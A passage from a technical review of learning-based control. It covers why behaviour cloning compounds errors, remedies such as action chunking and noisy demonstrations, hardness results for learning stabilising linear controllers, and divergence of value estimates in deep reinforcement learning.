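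Doing nothing would keep both plants stable, but it would not copy the expert's response to x₂. A learner that knew the plant's equations could restrict itself to stabilising policies. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the learned policy stabilises the loop with constants C and ρ, the extra cost is at most C·(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the action error summed over the steps of the expert's runs. For C = 1, L = 1 and ρ = 0.9, this factor is 30 for any horizon.

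### Policies that are not simple

The restriction to simple policies matters, as a one-variable version shows. Let the plant be x ← ξ·1.1·x + u, where the sign ξ is +1 or −1 and the learner does not know which. Near zero, a smooth policy is roughly u = k·x, and one of the two signs makes the deviation grow. Simchowitz and colleagues describe several ways out:

- Alternate between u = −1.1·x and u = +1.1·x. One of them sends x to zero, and it stays there.
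- Remember the past. The plant's first response gives away its sign, and the policy can cancel x from then on. This is a small case of adaptive control.
- Choose between the two actions at random. Each step either removes the deviation or multiplies it by 2.2. After 10 steps it survives with a probability of about 1 in 1,000, but is then about 2,700 times its original size.
- Switch sign according to the distance from zero, in ever narrower bands. This is deterministic but not smooth, and the deviation never grows by more than a factor of 4.84.

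These constructions are meant to help explain the theorem, and the gambling version would be unsuitable for a robot arm. But they suggest why robotics researchers have had success with policies that seem more elaborate than their tasks need. One example is the diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting guess. Researchers usually justify it by the variety of human demonstrations, but in the theorem's setting a more complicated policy could help even when the expert is perfectly consistent.

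Simchowitz and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-variable version of plant A with a milder instability. A clone that copied the response to x₂ and ignored x₁ would multiply a deviation by 1.125 per step, or 43-fold over 32 steps. They trained each policy on 8,192 demonstrations with five different seeds, and ran each trained version from 16 starting states for up to 32 steps. As the ordinary clone trained, its error on held-out expert data fell while its error when controlling the plant rose. Diffusion policies did better, and those that executed four or eight actions at a time did better still. Over long runs, random actions did better than every learned policy, because the plant is stable on its own and the errors from random actions did not build up.

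That last result also shows how artificial the benchmark is, since few real machines do well under random commands. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works in trained networks, but it is still unknown how often real tasks contain such a pair of plants.

### Unstable plants and well-spread data

None of these workarounds succeeds in general when the plant may be unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of plants, each still stabilised by its own expert, for which some algorithm achieves a small error ε on the expert's states. Yet every non-interactive algorithm incurs, on some member of the family, an extra cost of at least a constant times min(2^T·ε, 1), where T is the number of steps. An error can thus grow a thousandfold in ten steps. This holds even if the learner uses memory, randomness or abrupt switching.

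The theorem applies only when T ≤ ½·e^(d/8), where T is the horizon in steps and d is the number of state variables in the plant. A horizon of 100 steps therefore requires at least 43 state variables. The theorem does not cover a four-variable cart-pole at that horizon, although smooth clones can still fail on it.

Expert data that covers a wider range of states can prevent the problem. Suppose the expert's states at each step after the first have a smooth probability density, so that they fill a region instead of lying along a thin line. Suppose also that the expert stabilises the plant, both policies are smooth, and the clone's error is small enough to begin with. Then the extra cost is at most proportional to T times the clone's action error plus a small term for states near the edge of the region. This bound holds even if the plant itself is unstable.

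A smooth clone that matches the expert's actions throughout a region must also have nearly the same slope there. The demonstrations then determine how the clone responds to a deviation, which they did not do on plants A and B. The proof uses a lemma from earlier work on imitation, under which the clone stays within a distance r of the expert's path if its action error is below (1 − ρ)·r/C everywhere within that distance. For C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, an action error below a tenth of r is small enough.

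Skilled experts seldom produce data on how to act away from their usual path, because the better an expert is, the less it strays from that path. A clone trained on their demonstrations therefore learns little about what to do when it drifts off.

### Executing several actions at a time

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove guarantees for two practices that roboticists already use. In action chunking, the policy measures the state once, predicts a sequence of actions, and executes several of them before measuring again.

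This seems a strange remedy, since feedback is what normally corrects errors. But a clone's feedback may be the source of the instability. Take a plant x ← 0.8·x + u and a clone that has wrongly learned u = 0.3·x. The deviation then grows by a factor of 1.1 per step. Suppose the clone's idea of the plant is also wrong, so that it expects x to shrink by a factor of 0.8 per step. Its planned sequence of actions is then 0.3·x, 0.24·x, 0.192·x and so on. If it executes ℓ of them without looking, the deviation at the end is

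0.8^ℓ·(1 + 0.375·ℓ)

times what it was. For ℓ = 1 this is 1.1 and for ℓ = 4 it is 1.02, but for ℓ = 8 it is 0.67. Both the plant and the policy are unchanged, and the loop has become stable because the plant has had time to damp the clone's mistakes before the clone reacts to them.

The theorem requires the plant to be stable in open loop, in the sense defined above, and the planned actions to come from a smooth policy that would stabilise some imagined plant, which need not resemble the real one. If the executed chunks are long enough, the squared error along the whole run is at most a constant, independent of the horizon, times the squared action error on the expert's states. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the plant and the policy. Predicting long sequences but executing only the first action of each does not give this guarantee.

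Legged robots and cart-poles fail the stability condition, but robot arms often meet it because engineers have the network output a desired hand position and use a fast conventional controller to drive the motors towards it. The arm and that controller together form a stable plant that the network controls.

Zhang and colleagues first used a six-variable version of plant A, with 100 demonstrations of 64 steps each and chunks of 1 to 16 actions. Every clone reached a training error of at most 0.000001. In use, the error of the clone that measured at every step still compounded exponentially, and chunking reduced it.

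Their more realistic task was "tool hang" from robomimic, a set of simulated arm tasks. The demonstrations came from a deterministic network that received the full state, so neither varied human behaviour nor missing information could explain any benefit. The clones learned from 50 or 100 successful demonstrations, and each configuration had three trained models, each tested in 50 runs. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate considerably, while training the network to predict further ahead mattered less. Success fell again with very long chunks, since 32 actions at 20 per second leave the arm without feedback for about a second and a half. Chunking made performance much worse on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without such a low-level controller.

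Other explanations of why chunking helps have not been ruled out. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) mentions recent proposals that chunks let a policy represent behaviour that depends on the past, or make up for a short observation history. It also describes a test of the stability condition on a particular task. A program alters one action, replays the remaining actions unchanged, and fits an exponential rate to how the difference from the original run grows or shrinks. This rate is in effect a Lyapunov exponent over a short stretch of the run, and it can vary from state to state.

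### Disturbing the expert on purpose

The other practice that Zhang and colleagues analyse is to add random noise to the expert's actions while the expert controls the plant, but record the actions the expert intended. The clone's training data then include the expert's recoveries from small deviations.

In the scalar loop from the first section, a stabilising gain and a non-stabilising gain produce almost the same actions near the target. If noise pushes the state from x = 0.01 to x = 0.5, the difference between their actions grows 50-fold, and the squared error that training minimises grows 2,500-fold.

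This remedy applies even when the plant is unstable in open loop, provided that the expert stabilises it and that the plant and both policies are smooth. If half of the demonstrations are noisy and half are clean, the squared error along the run is at most of order T/σ² times the squared action error on this mixture, where σ is the size of the noise. Larger noise therefore helps, up to a limit set by the smoothness of the plant and policies. The noise need not move the state in every direction, because a clone's errors enter the plant through its actions, as the noise does. The directions in which errors grow fastest are therefore also those in which the noise moves the state most.

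The clean demonstrations can expose errors that the noisy ones miss. Consider the plant x ← x + u with many state variables and an expert that chooses u = −x. With noise, the state almost always lies at a distance of about σ from zero, so a clone that errs only very close to zero fits all the noisy data perfectly. Without noise, the state reaches zero in one step, so a single clean demonstration exposes the error.

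Zhang and colleagues tested cloning on two plants that are unstable in open loop, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, a simulated human figure. For each setting, they trained five clones and tested them on 100 runs of 300 steps each. On HalfCheetah, enough noise in the demonstrations improved the clones to about the level of DAgger and of DART, a method that shapes the noise to resemble the learner's errors. DAgger and DART received the same total number of demonstrations, spread over five rounds. On Humanoid, they sometimes did worse than plain noise. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones ruined the clones' performance on HalfCheetah when the noise reached about 0.4 on each action, on a scale from −1 to 1.

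The experts for both tasks were trained by reinforcement learning, and the HalfCheetah expert used SAC. Young and Pugeault found that SAC controllers on simulated running tasks tend to be chaotic, so this expert may not satisfy the theorem's assumption of a stable closed loop. Noise may therefore help even where that assumption fails, for reasons the proof does not cover.

A larger network still needs demonstrations that include disturbances. In *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?*, Smith, Andrews and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, to swing up and balance cart-poles of unknown mass and length. It first received up to 50 steps of data on each cart-pole moving without any applied force. The training demonstrations came from an expert that knew the masses and lengths, with random disturbances to the state near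 the upright position. The transformer stabilised 86% of 100 new cart-poles, but only 5% when trained without the disturbances. A fixed controller designed for the average cart-pole stabilised 78%, so most of the improvement only brought the network level with a simple conventional design.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Like DAgger, a reinforcement learning program that gathers its own data visits the states its policy leads to. The nearest proof for this setting is in *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026), where a controller has to stabilise a model of plasma, a gas of charged particles, from partial measurements. Errors grow exponentially under behaviour cloning, but at most polynomially over long horizons if a sufficiently regular policy has a small imitation error on its own runs.

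Reinforcement learning, however, lacks the expert that tells DAgger the right action in each state. It has only the reward, so a policy learns to correct a deviation only if it tries a better action there and the return reflects the improvement. With the cart-pole's reward of +1 per step, a slow instability may not lower the return at all. Suppose the lean starts at 0.05 radians and grows by 0.2% per step. After 500 steps it is about 7.8° and the episode ends with a full score, so the return gives no signal to correct the growth. If the controller kept running, the pole would pass the 12° limit at about step 717.

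Simchowitz and colleagues prove that offline reinforcement learning has the same problem of compounding errors as imitation learning when its logs come from a single good controller. Logs from clumsy or varied controllers may contain the deviations that a good controller's logs lack, but the researchers leave open how much of this data is needed.

Compounding error can also return after training on the policy's own states, because the states the controller meets in use may differ from those in training. This happens if the training runs came from an inaccurate learned model, or if the physical machine differs from the simulator. Exploration noise can have a similar effect. It spreads the states visited during training, as noise on an expert's actions does, but operators usually switch it off afterwards. The controller then settles into a narrow region near the target that it may rarely have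 visited in training, like the clone that erred only close to zero.

Plants A and B show most clearly what a learner gains from access to the plant. If the learner sets x₁ to 0.01, holds x₂ at zero and applies no control, the next value of x₁ is 0.0125 on plant A and about −0.0094 on plant B. The learner can therefore identify the plant from one deliberate deviation, which it could not do from any number of perfect demonstrations. The same approach can take many more trials on a plant that has dozens of unknown directions and may fall over during the test.

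## Proofs about how hard it is to learn a stabilising controller

A learner that can experiment on the plant still needs enough data and a training signal that guides it towards a stabilising controller. Most proofs about these requirements concern linear plants, in which each state variable at the next time step is a weighted sum of the current state variables and inputs. Many machines behave almost linearly near their target state, so a method that fails on linear plants is likely to fail on those machines too.

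### Policy gradient on a linear plant

The standard test problem is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which has a linear plant and a cost that sums the squares of states and actions over an infinite time horizon. If the designer knows the plant's equations, textbook formulas give the best controller, a linear rule u = −K·x. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that policy gradient can find the same rule without the equations if it starts from a controller that already stabilises the plant.

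The scalar loop from the first section, with factor c = 1.1 − k, shows why the start matters. With equal weights on x² and u² and a start at x = 1, the total cost is

(1 + k²) / (1 − c²)

if c lies between −1 and 1, and infinite otherwise. The best gain is about 0.70, with a cost of 1.77. The cost is 5.5 at k = 0.2, 51 at k = 0.11 and 505 at k = 0.101. From k = 0.1 downwards it is infinite. A gain of 0.05 is closer to stability than a gain of 0, but both have the same infinite cost, so there is no slope to follow.

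Among stabilising gains, descent works even though the cost is not convex. With three or more state variables, the average of two good gain matrices can have infinite cost. Fazel and colleagues show that the cost nevertheless satisfies gradient domination:

C(K) − C(K\*) ≤ constant · |slope at K|²

Here K\* is the best gain. The slope can therefore be zero only at the optimum, so gradient descent cannot get stuck elsewhere. The starting states must vary in every direction, and the steps must be small enough not to cross into the unstable region.

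Without the equations, the program makes small random changes to K, runs each changed controller and estimates the slope from the costs. The amount of data needed is polynomial in the size of the problem, the required accuracy and the cost of the starting controller. A controller near the edge of stability has a high cost, so starting from one takes more data. For natural policy gradient, one of the analysed variants, the guaranteed step size in the scalar example is about 78 times smaller when starting from k = 0.101 than from k = 0.2.

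Fazel and colleagues suspect that any local search needs a stabilising start, and suggest a finite horizon as the simplest way to avoid this requirement. Another way is to discount the cost. A discounted cost is finite whenever γ·c² is below 1, so at γ = 0.8 even the uncontrolled plant has a finite cost. The program can improve the gain at that discount, raise γ a little and repeat. Zeng, Ozay and Sznaier (2026), in *Benefits of Linear Dynamic State Feedback in Co-stabilization*, use such a schedule and start from a gain of zero. They stop only when the undiscounted loop is stable. This check is necessary because a finite discounted cost does not prove that the loop is stable. At γ = 0.99, for example, the cost is finite for any c up to 1.005.

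### One unknown sign

Suppose the plant is x ← 1.2·x + b·u + w, where w is random noise of standard deviation 1 and b is either +0.01 or −0.01. With the controller u = −k·x, each step multiplies the state by 1.2 − b·k before adding noise. Stability requires k to be between 20 and 220 if b is positive and between −220 and −20 if b is negative, so no single gain works for both.

*How are policy gradient methods affected by the limits of control?* (Ziemann, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2022) uses pairs of this kind to prove that no method can estimate the policy gradient with bounded error on every scalar plant. Any gain with a finite cost on one member of the pair has an infinite cost on the other.

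Zeng and colleagues prove that giving the linear controller a memory doesn't help. The growth factors of a linear loop are the roots of a polynomial with leading coefficient 1. The controller stabilises the loop only if every root has magnitude below 1, in which case the polynomial is positive at 1.2. But its value there is −b times a number that depends only on the controller, so the same controller can't make it positive for both signs of b.

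The learner therefore has to find the sign from data. If it applies inputs of size 1, each measurement contains an effect of 0.01 plus noise of size 1. Averaging 10,000 measurements reduces the noise to the size of the effect, and the learner then guesses the sign correctly about 84% of the time. With 40,000 measurements, it is right about 98% of the time. Without control, the plant's state would grow about 80-million-fold in 100 steps, so the measurements have to come from many short runs.

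Most of the difficulty comes from the limit on the inputs. With inputs ten times as large, the learner needs only a hundredth of the measurements, and a single input of 1,000 reveals the sign almost at once. Engineers can run such a test in a simulator but may not be able to on a physical machine.

Uncertainty about the strength of the input is much less serious than uncertainty about its sign. If the learner knows that b is positive, a gain k stabilises the plant whenever b·k is between 0.2 and 2.2, so one controller can cover an 11-fold range of input strengths.

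### Plants with few inputs

The effect of 0.01 may seem arbitrary, but effects this weak arise naturally when an input has to pass through several parts of a machine. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, study underactuated plants, which have fewer inputs than state variables. Their example is a chain:

x₁ ← x₁ ± μ·x₂ + w

x₂ ← μ·x₃, and so on, down to xₙ ← μ·u

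The coupling μ is below 1, and the learner is not given the sign in the first line. Without control, noise makes x₁ wander further and further from zero. The learner can stop this only through x₂, and the correct sign of its response to x₁ depends on the unknown sign. An input of size 1 is multiplied by μ at every link, so it reaches x₁ with size μⁿ. With μ = 0.5 and ten state variables, that is about 0.001.

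The controllability index, written κ, is the number of steps the inputs need before they can influence every direction of the state. It equals n for the chain. For a robot arm with a motor at each joint it is typically 2, because the motors change the velocities in one step and the positions in the next. Tsiamis and colleagues prove that, if every link has a strength of at least μ, some plant with index κ requires

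N·σ² ≥ ½·(1/μ)^(2κ−2)·((1 − μ)/μ)²·ln(1/(3δ))

Here N is the number of samples, σ² is the upper limit on the average squared input, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With μ = 0.5, inputs of size 1 and a 5% allowed probability of failure, the minimum N is about 250,000 for κ = 10 and 260 billion for κ = 20.

They also prove an upper bound on the amount of data needed, which is exponential in κ. The learner applies random inputs, fits the plant's equations by least squares, and designs a controller that tolerates the remaining error. If κ grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of state variables, the amount of data needed is polynomial in that number. Both theorems need the lower limit on coupling strength, because an arbitrarily weak link can require arbitrarily many samples. The upper bound also doesn't cover plants whose state grows exponentially without control.

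Learning to stabilise the chain is hard because its couplings weaken the signal and noise enters only at x₁. If noise also entered at x₂, the learner could observe how x₁ responded without sending a signal down the whole chain. Tsiamis and colleagues leave open whether stabilisation can be exponentially hard without these features.

Their second result has neither restriction. It concerns regret, the extra cost incurred during learning compared with the best controller. In a chain of integrators, each variable accumulates the one behind it, so small test inputs can build up into large deviations. Regret over T steps then grows like √T times a factor exponential in κ, even when noise enters everywhere and the couplings equal 1. Regret is large because the test inputs disturb the plant too much, unlike in the first chain, where they have too little effect.

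### Easy to identify but hard to stabilise

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems*, answered part of the open question. In their plants, noise excites every state variable, and estimating the parameters to a fixed accuracy can be easy. The first variable grows by a factor r > 1 and receives a signal through a chain with coupling v. The input may also act directly on the first variable, with small strength m.

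Compare the plant with m = 0 and the plant with

m = 2·(2v/(r − 1))ⁿ

where v is less than (r − 1)/2. As n increases, the two plants become exponentially similar, yet no fixed linear gain stabilises both. The learner must therefore measure m with an accuracy that improves exponentially with n. For r = 2, v = 0.25 and ten state variables, m is about 0.002. With unit noise and inputs, the theorem requires about a million samples for 95% reliability.

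One test used a favourable case in which the learner knew everything except m. The learner estimated m by least squares and computed the LQR controller from the estimate. The experiment was run 200 times for each number of state variables, n, to find how much data was needed for 90% of the controllers to stabilise the true plant. The amount still grew exponentially with n.

These results assume that the final controller has no memory. Zeng and colleagues (2026) show that a linear controller with memory can stabilise both plants in the 2023 pair, so the learner no longer has to tell them apart. Their proof covers only this pair and does not establish how much memory the controller needs. Memory does not help with the type of pair that Tsiamis and colleagues used, where the sign of a coupling is unknown, if the first variable grows on its own.

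A single memoryless linear controller can stabilise two scalar plants with the same input strength if and only if their growth factors differ by less than 2. If the controller also uses the previous state, this limit rises to 4.

### Noisy gradients near the limits of control

Even when policy gradient starts from a stabilising controller, the gradient can be hard to estimate. Ziemann and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error of any gradient estimate near the best controller. For an unstable scalar plant, this bound tends to infinity as the effect of the input tends to zero.

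They also simulated the case a = 1, where the plant neither grows nor decays on its own, in runs of 100 steps. One estimator fitted the plant's equations and calculated the slope from them. The other made random changes to K, as in Fazel and colleagues' method. Both became extremely noisy as b approached zero.

A plant can have noisy gradients even if it is stable without control. In one example, each variable in a chain decays on its own but receives twice the value of the next variable. The error bound for d state variables is proportional to 4^d divided by the square root of the amount of data, so each added variable requires 16 times as much data to keep the bound constant. If the learner has only noisy sensors, weak sensors have the same effect as weak inputs, and rescaling the state variables cannot remove that effect.

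Training directly for stability instead of reward might avoid these problems. In *Sample Complexity of Policy Gradient for Log-Growth Control*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) analyse a scalar plant whose input strength B changes randomly at every step. Under the controller u = K·x, each step multiplies the state x by a·(1 + B·K), and training minimises the loop's Lyapunov exponent, here the average of ln|a·(1 + B·K)|.

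At the best K, some possible value of B makes the factor 1 + B·K zero. If B is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the best K is about −0.835, and B ≈ 1.2 sends the state to zero in one step. A single-step estimate of the slope contains B/(1 + B·K), which grows without bound as B approaches that value and has infinite variance. Values of B just above and just below it produce errors of opposite sign. Pan and colleagues pair each observation with its mirror image so that these errors cancel. Given the distribution of B, the number of samples needed for a final error of η is then proportional to 1/η, up to logarithmic factors. Their guarantee again requires a stabilising gain to start from.

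### How typical the hard plants are

The hard examples assume a learner that knows almost nothing about the system. Several of the proofs rely on the learner not knowing the sign of the input's effect, but an engineer usually knows that pushing a cart to the right accelerates it to the right. Many machines also have a low controllability index. The linearised cart-pole has an index of 4, and the bound of Tsiamis and colleagues is then only about 60 samples at μ = 0.5.

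Even at a low index of κ = 4, the same bound is about 77 million samples when μ = 0.1. Weak links are common in sampled models of machines, because a velocity of 1 metre per second changes a position by only 0.02 metres in 0.02 seconds. But physics fixes the sign of that link, so the theorem's worst case does not apply to it. The worst case is more realistic for a long flexible structure, or a network with an actuator at only one end, where the designer does not know how distant parts respond.

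The learner may also need to control only a small part of a large plant. *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025) presents a method that first estimates the unstable modes, the patterns of motion that grow without control, and then learns a controller for those alone. With ℓ unstable modes, p inputs and n state variables, the number of samples grows mainly as ℓ²·p + n, compared with n²·p for learning on the whole state. For two unstable modes, one input and 1,000 state variables, this is about 1,000 instead of 1,000,000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

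This result doesn't contradict the exponential lower bounds. Tsiamis and colleagues point out that the constants in such polynomial formulas depend on the plant and can grow exponentially with its size. The number of state variables is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which depends more on how strongly the inputs affect the unstable modes and how much the designer already knows about that effect.

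### Training objectives without a slope

On a linear plant, an unstable controller can have infinite cost. A walking robot's cost stays finite even when the closed loop is unstable, because its joints have limited travel. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) show in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* that even when the cost is finite, its gradient with respect to the controller's parameters may not exist.

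Suppose an update changes one parameter of the policy by a small amount δ. After t steps, the new trajectory differs from the old one by roughly δ·e^(λt), where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. Discounting multiplies the effect of that step by γᵗ. If λ is below −ln γ, the product shrinks with time, and the training objective changes at most in proportion to δ. If λ is above −ln γ, later steps contribute more than earlier ones until the trajectories are as far apart as the machine allows. That takes about ln(1/δ)/λ steps, by which time the discount has fallen to

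γ^(ln(1/δ)/λ) = δ^(−ln γ/λ)

The objective can therefore change by an amount of this order. The power of δ is called the Hölder exponent. A function with an ordinary slope has an exponent of at least 1. With an exponent below 1, the change divided by δ can grow without limit as δ shrinks, so the function may have no slope.

For γ = 0.99, the threshold −ln γ is about 0.01, which corresponds to deviations growing by 1% per step. If λ is 0.05, the Hölder exponent is about 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. Making the update ten times smaller then reduces the possible change in the objective by a factor of only 1.6, and a parameter change of one millionth can still alter the objective by about 6% of its scale. A gradient estimate may pick up these fluctuations and fail to give a useful update direction. Lowering γ to 0.9 raises the threshold to 0.105 and restores smoothness for this λ, but the objective then covers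 only about the next 10 steps.

The theorem limits how rough the objective can be, but does not prove that it is rough whenever λ exceeds the threshold. With a constant cost, for example, the objective is flat whatever the plant does. Wang and colleagues show that the limit is attainable with the plant x ← θ·x, clipped to stay between −1 and 1, and a cost of |x| per step. For θ above 1, the cost stays at zero if the state starts at exactly zero, but from any small δ > 0 the state grows to 1 and the cost is then 1 per step. The value function at zero has the predicted exponent when θ exceeds 1/γ. This plant isn't chaotic, so an unstable resting point is enough to make the value function this rough.

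They also tested three simulated machines controlled by small neural networks with random weights. To estimate the Hölder exponent, they made random changes of different sizes to the weights and measured how the spread of the objective varied with the size of the change. The exponent was about 0.99 for an inverted pendulum, consistent with an ordinary slope, and about 0.43 at γ = 0.9 for an acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion. The objective for a one-legged hopper was also far from smooth. For the acrobot and hopper, the objective became more jagged as γ increased to 0.99.

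If the plant and policy are smooth, the objective over a finite run always has a gradient, as Wang and colleagues note, and their tests counted only the first 1,000 steps. But that gradient can be enormous. With λ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, a deviation's discounted effect can grow by a factor of around 10¹⁷ over 1,000 steps if nothing limits it. The gradient may then describe the objective only over parameter changes far smaller than any practical update.

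These tests used random weights, so they describe the objective near the start of training. The same problem could arise later in training on the walking tasks where Young and Pugeault found chaotic closed loops, if the exponents there exceed the threshold set by γ.

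## Experiments on training runs that diverge or collapse

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained many variants of the deep Q-network on 57 Atari video games and recorded the largest value estimate in each run. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, so all true values had to lie between −100 and 100. They called any estimate outside this range soft divergence, to distinguish it from growth without limit.

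The variants differed in how the program computed its targets (four rules), how many observed rewards it added up before bootstrapping (1, 3 or 10), the size of the network (four sizes), and how it sampled past steps from the buffer (seven schemes). Most of the sampling schemes used prioritised replay, which picks steps with large errors more often and so makes the data more off-policy. This gave 336 settings per game and, with three repeats of each, about 57,000 runs across all the games, each lasting roughly 20 million frames.

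No run diverged without limit, meaning that none produced a number too large for the computer to represent. This test is lenient, because 32-bit floating-point numbers can reach about 10³⁸. But estimates that passed a million early in training usually fell back below 100 later, much as they do in the two-state example with a second learnable number.

Soft divergence occurred in 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning, and in 94% of those that bootstrapped after a single step.

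### How the usual stabilisers act on the update

A target network slows the feedback in the value update but doesn't remove it. In the two-state example, with updates only at the first state and a step size of 0.1, w grows about 11,500-fold in 100 updates. If a delayed copy refreshed every 100 updates supplies the targets, the target stays at 1.98 times the value w had at the last refresh. w then slightly less than doubles over the same 100 updates, but it still diverges. The delay may help more in a large network. Achiam and colleagues speculate that it gives bad updates time to average out, or lets the program collect missing data before an error spreads.

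Double estimation addresses a bias in Q-learning. The maximum over actions tends to pick an action whose estimate happens to be too high. If ten actions are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is on average 1.54 too high. The target passes this excess back to the preceding state, where the maximum adds another 1.54. At γ = 0.99 the total excess settles at about 150, so this bias alone could push estimates past 100. In double Q-learning, one network chooses the action and another evaluates it, so an error that leads the first network to choose an action does not raise the second network's estimate.

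Van Hasselt and colleagues separated the effects of the two remedies by testing a variant in which the delayed copy chooses the action and the current network evaluates it. This variant corrects the overestimation but leaves the fast feedback in place, and it reduced soft divergence from 61% to 33% of runs. In ordinary double Q-learning, where the delayed copy evaluates the action, soft divergence occurred in about 10% of runs.

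Under Q-learning, going from 1-step to 10-step returns cut soft divergence from 94% of runs to 21%. Ten-step returns discount the later estimate by γ¹⁰, or 0.90, which seems too little to explain the drop. The bias from the maximum may explain part of it, because a ten-step target takes the maximum only once every ten steps. In the example with ten equal actions, the excess then settles at about 15 instead of 150.

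Off-policy data still caused instability when the other remedies were in place. Going from uniform sampling to the strongest prioritisation raised the share of affected runs from 52% to 77% for Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. Larger networks also made Q-learning less stable, with 67% of runs affected compared with 53% for small ones. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a more flexible network should behave more like a table.

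Runs with soft divergence tended to play worse, but some played well with value estimates around 1,000, presumably because the ranking of the actions was still roughly right. The setting with the best median score even used plain Q-learning, with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform sampling.

### Value learning for simulated machines

In an Atari game, the program can compare the critic's value estimates for every button. A controller that applies continuous forces can't compare every option, so it has to train an actor to find actions that the critic rates highly. The actor may choose an action that the critic overrates because the training data don't cover it. The divergence rates measured in games may therefore not apply to machines.

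Achiam and colleagues tested value learning without the usual stabilisers on five simulated machines, including HalfCheetah, a one-legged hopper and a swimmer. Their algorithm, PreQN, counteracts generalisation directly instead of using a target network, a second critic or the Adam optimiser, which adds momentum to updates and adapts their size. For each batch of recorded steps, PreQN computes the generalisation matrix K from their contraction analysis, then solves for the weight change that moves each estimate in the batch towards its own target with as little spillover as possible. Finally, it shrinks the weight change until the estimates move in almost exactly the intended direction.

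With networks of sine units, PreQN was stable over seven seeds per task and performed about as well as TD3 and SAC. It did better on the swimmer and the four-legged Ant, and worse on the hopper. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, PreQN occasionally diverged. Lowering the learning rate prevented this but reduced performance. ReLU networks had also shown some of the largest spillover when Achiam and colleagues measured K before training.

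Target networks are therefore unnecessary on these tasks if something else controls the spillover. Achiam and colleagues did not run TD3 or SAC without the stabilisers, so their results do not show how much those algorithms depend on target networks. PreQN's updates also take a lot of computation, and the researchers' implementation of it was more than 50% slower than their implementation of SAC.

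Soft divergence also depends on which steps the buffer contains. In *QGRAPH-Bounded Q-Learning*, Hoppe and Toussaint (2020) used a task in which a point moves in a plane and receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. They trained a very small critic on each of the 15 non-empty subsets of four recorded steps, with ten seeds per subset. Some value estimates left the range of possible values, but none grew without limit.

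The critic was almost perfect for steps that end at the goal, where the target contains no estimate, and nearly as consistent for steps with a recorded path to the goal. Estimates varied more between seeds at "loose ends", where the recording stops before the goal, and most where the recorded steps form a loop that never reaches it. Loose ends are common in control because a run that reaches its time limit ends in a state with no recorded successor. Once a cart-pole controller always balances the pole, all its new runs end this way unless the program treats the time limit as a true ending.

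### Many updates for each new sample

To save steps on the plant, researchers often update the network several times for every new step. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of making many updates per step in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*. They collected 1,000 random steps on a simulated task in which a finger spins an object, then trained SAC for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates before collecting more data.

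The critic's value estimates started at a reasonable level and then diverged, and more updates made them diverge further. Afterwards, the controller took longer to learn. The estimates were far too high even on the data the critic was trained on. This doesn't fit the earlier explanation by Nikishin and colleagues, who attributed such failures to overfitting, in which the network fits its first experiences too closely. An overfitted critic should be accurate on its training data.

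Hussing and colleagues suspected that actions missing from the data caused the divergence. Adding a penalty that kept the actor close to the recorded actions made the divergence much smaller but did not eliminate it. They think the critic overrates an unrecorded action, bootstrapping carries the error into the targets, and Adam's momentum keeps pushing the estimates up. SAC already takes the lower of two critics' estimates to reduce overestimation, but this was not enough to prevent the divergence. Weight decay and dropout, two standard regularization methods, helped somewhat but needed separate tuning for each task.

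The experiment is an artificial worst case, but a similar divergence occurred in ordinary training. On a simulated humanoid runner with 32 updates per step, the values diverged at unpredictable times, including late in training.

The remedy takes one line of code. If f is the list of outputs from the critic's last hidden layer, the estimate becomes

Q = w·f / |f|

where w contains the weights of the final layer. Whatever the action, Q now cannot be larger than the length of w, so the earlier layers can no longer produce a huge value by extrapolating. In the two-state example, the features 1 and 2 would both become 1. The estimate would be w and the target 0.99w, so every update would shrink w. The two states would also become indistinguishable, but a real network has many features and can still separate states by the direction of f. Normalisation does not limit w itself, which is why the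 2024 convergence proof for wide networks also requires bounded weights.

With this normalisation, the values no longer diverged, even after 100,000 updates on the first 1,000 steps. Hussing and colleagues then compared it with standard SAC on a benchmark of 15 simulated control tasks, using ten seeds and either 8 or 32 updates per step. Normalisation gave clearly better returns in both settings. With 8 updates per step, it matched a method that makes 32 updates per step and periodically resets the network, then retrains it from the stored data.

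More recent research aims at larger networks. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing $|Q|$ Is Not* (2026) cites two such designs, hyperspherical normalisation and SimBa, which favours simple functions so that networks can have more parameters. The paper studies early warning of value divergence in SAC at high update ratios, which was still a problem in September 2026. It treats growing values as more serious than rank collapse, in which the network's features shrink to a few independent directions. But in some earlier runs by Hussing and colleagues, inflated values came down after enough new data, while some networks with collapsed features remained stuck.

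### Collapse after successful learning

A policy can also collapse because it stops receiving useful rewards. *Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) demonstrates this in simulated auctions, where a bidder that always bids below a threshold of 5 wins nothing and pays nothing. Bids started at around 10, so the policy received useful rewards from the beginning. With one learning rate, all three actor-critic runs improved substantially, but then their rewards fell to near zero and stayed there.

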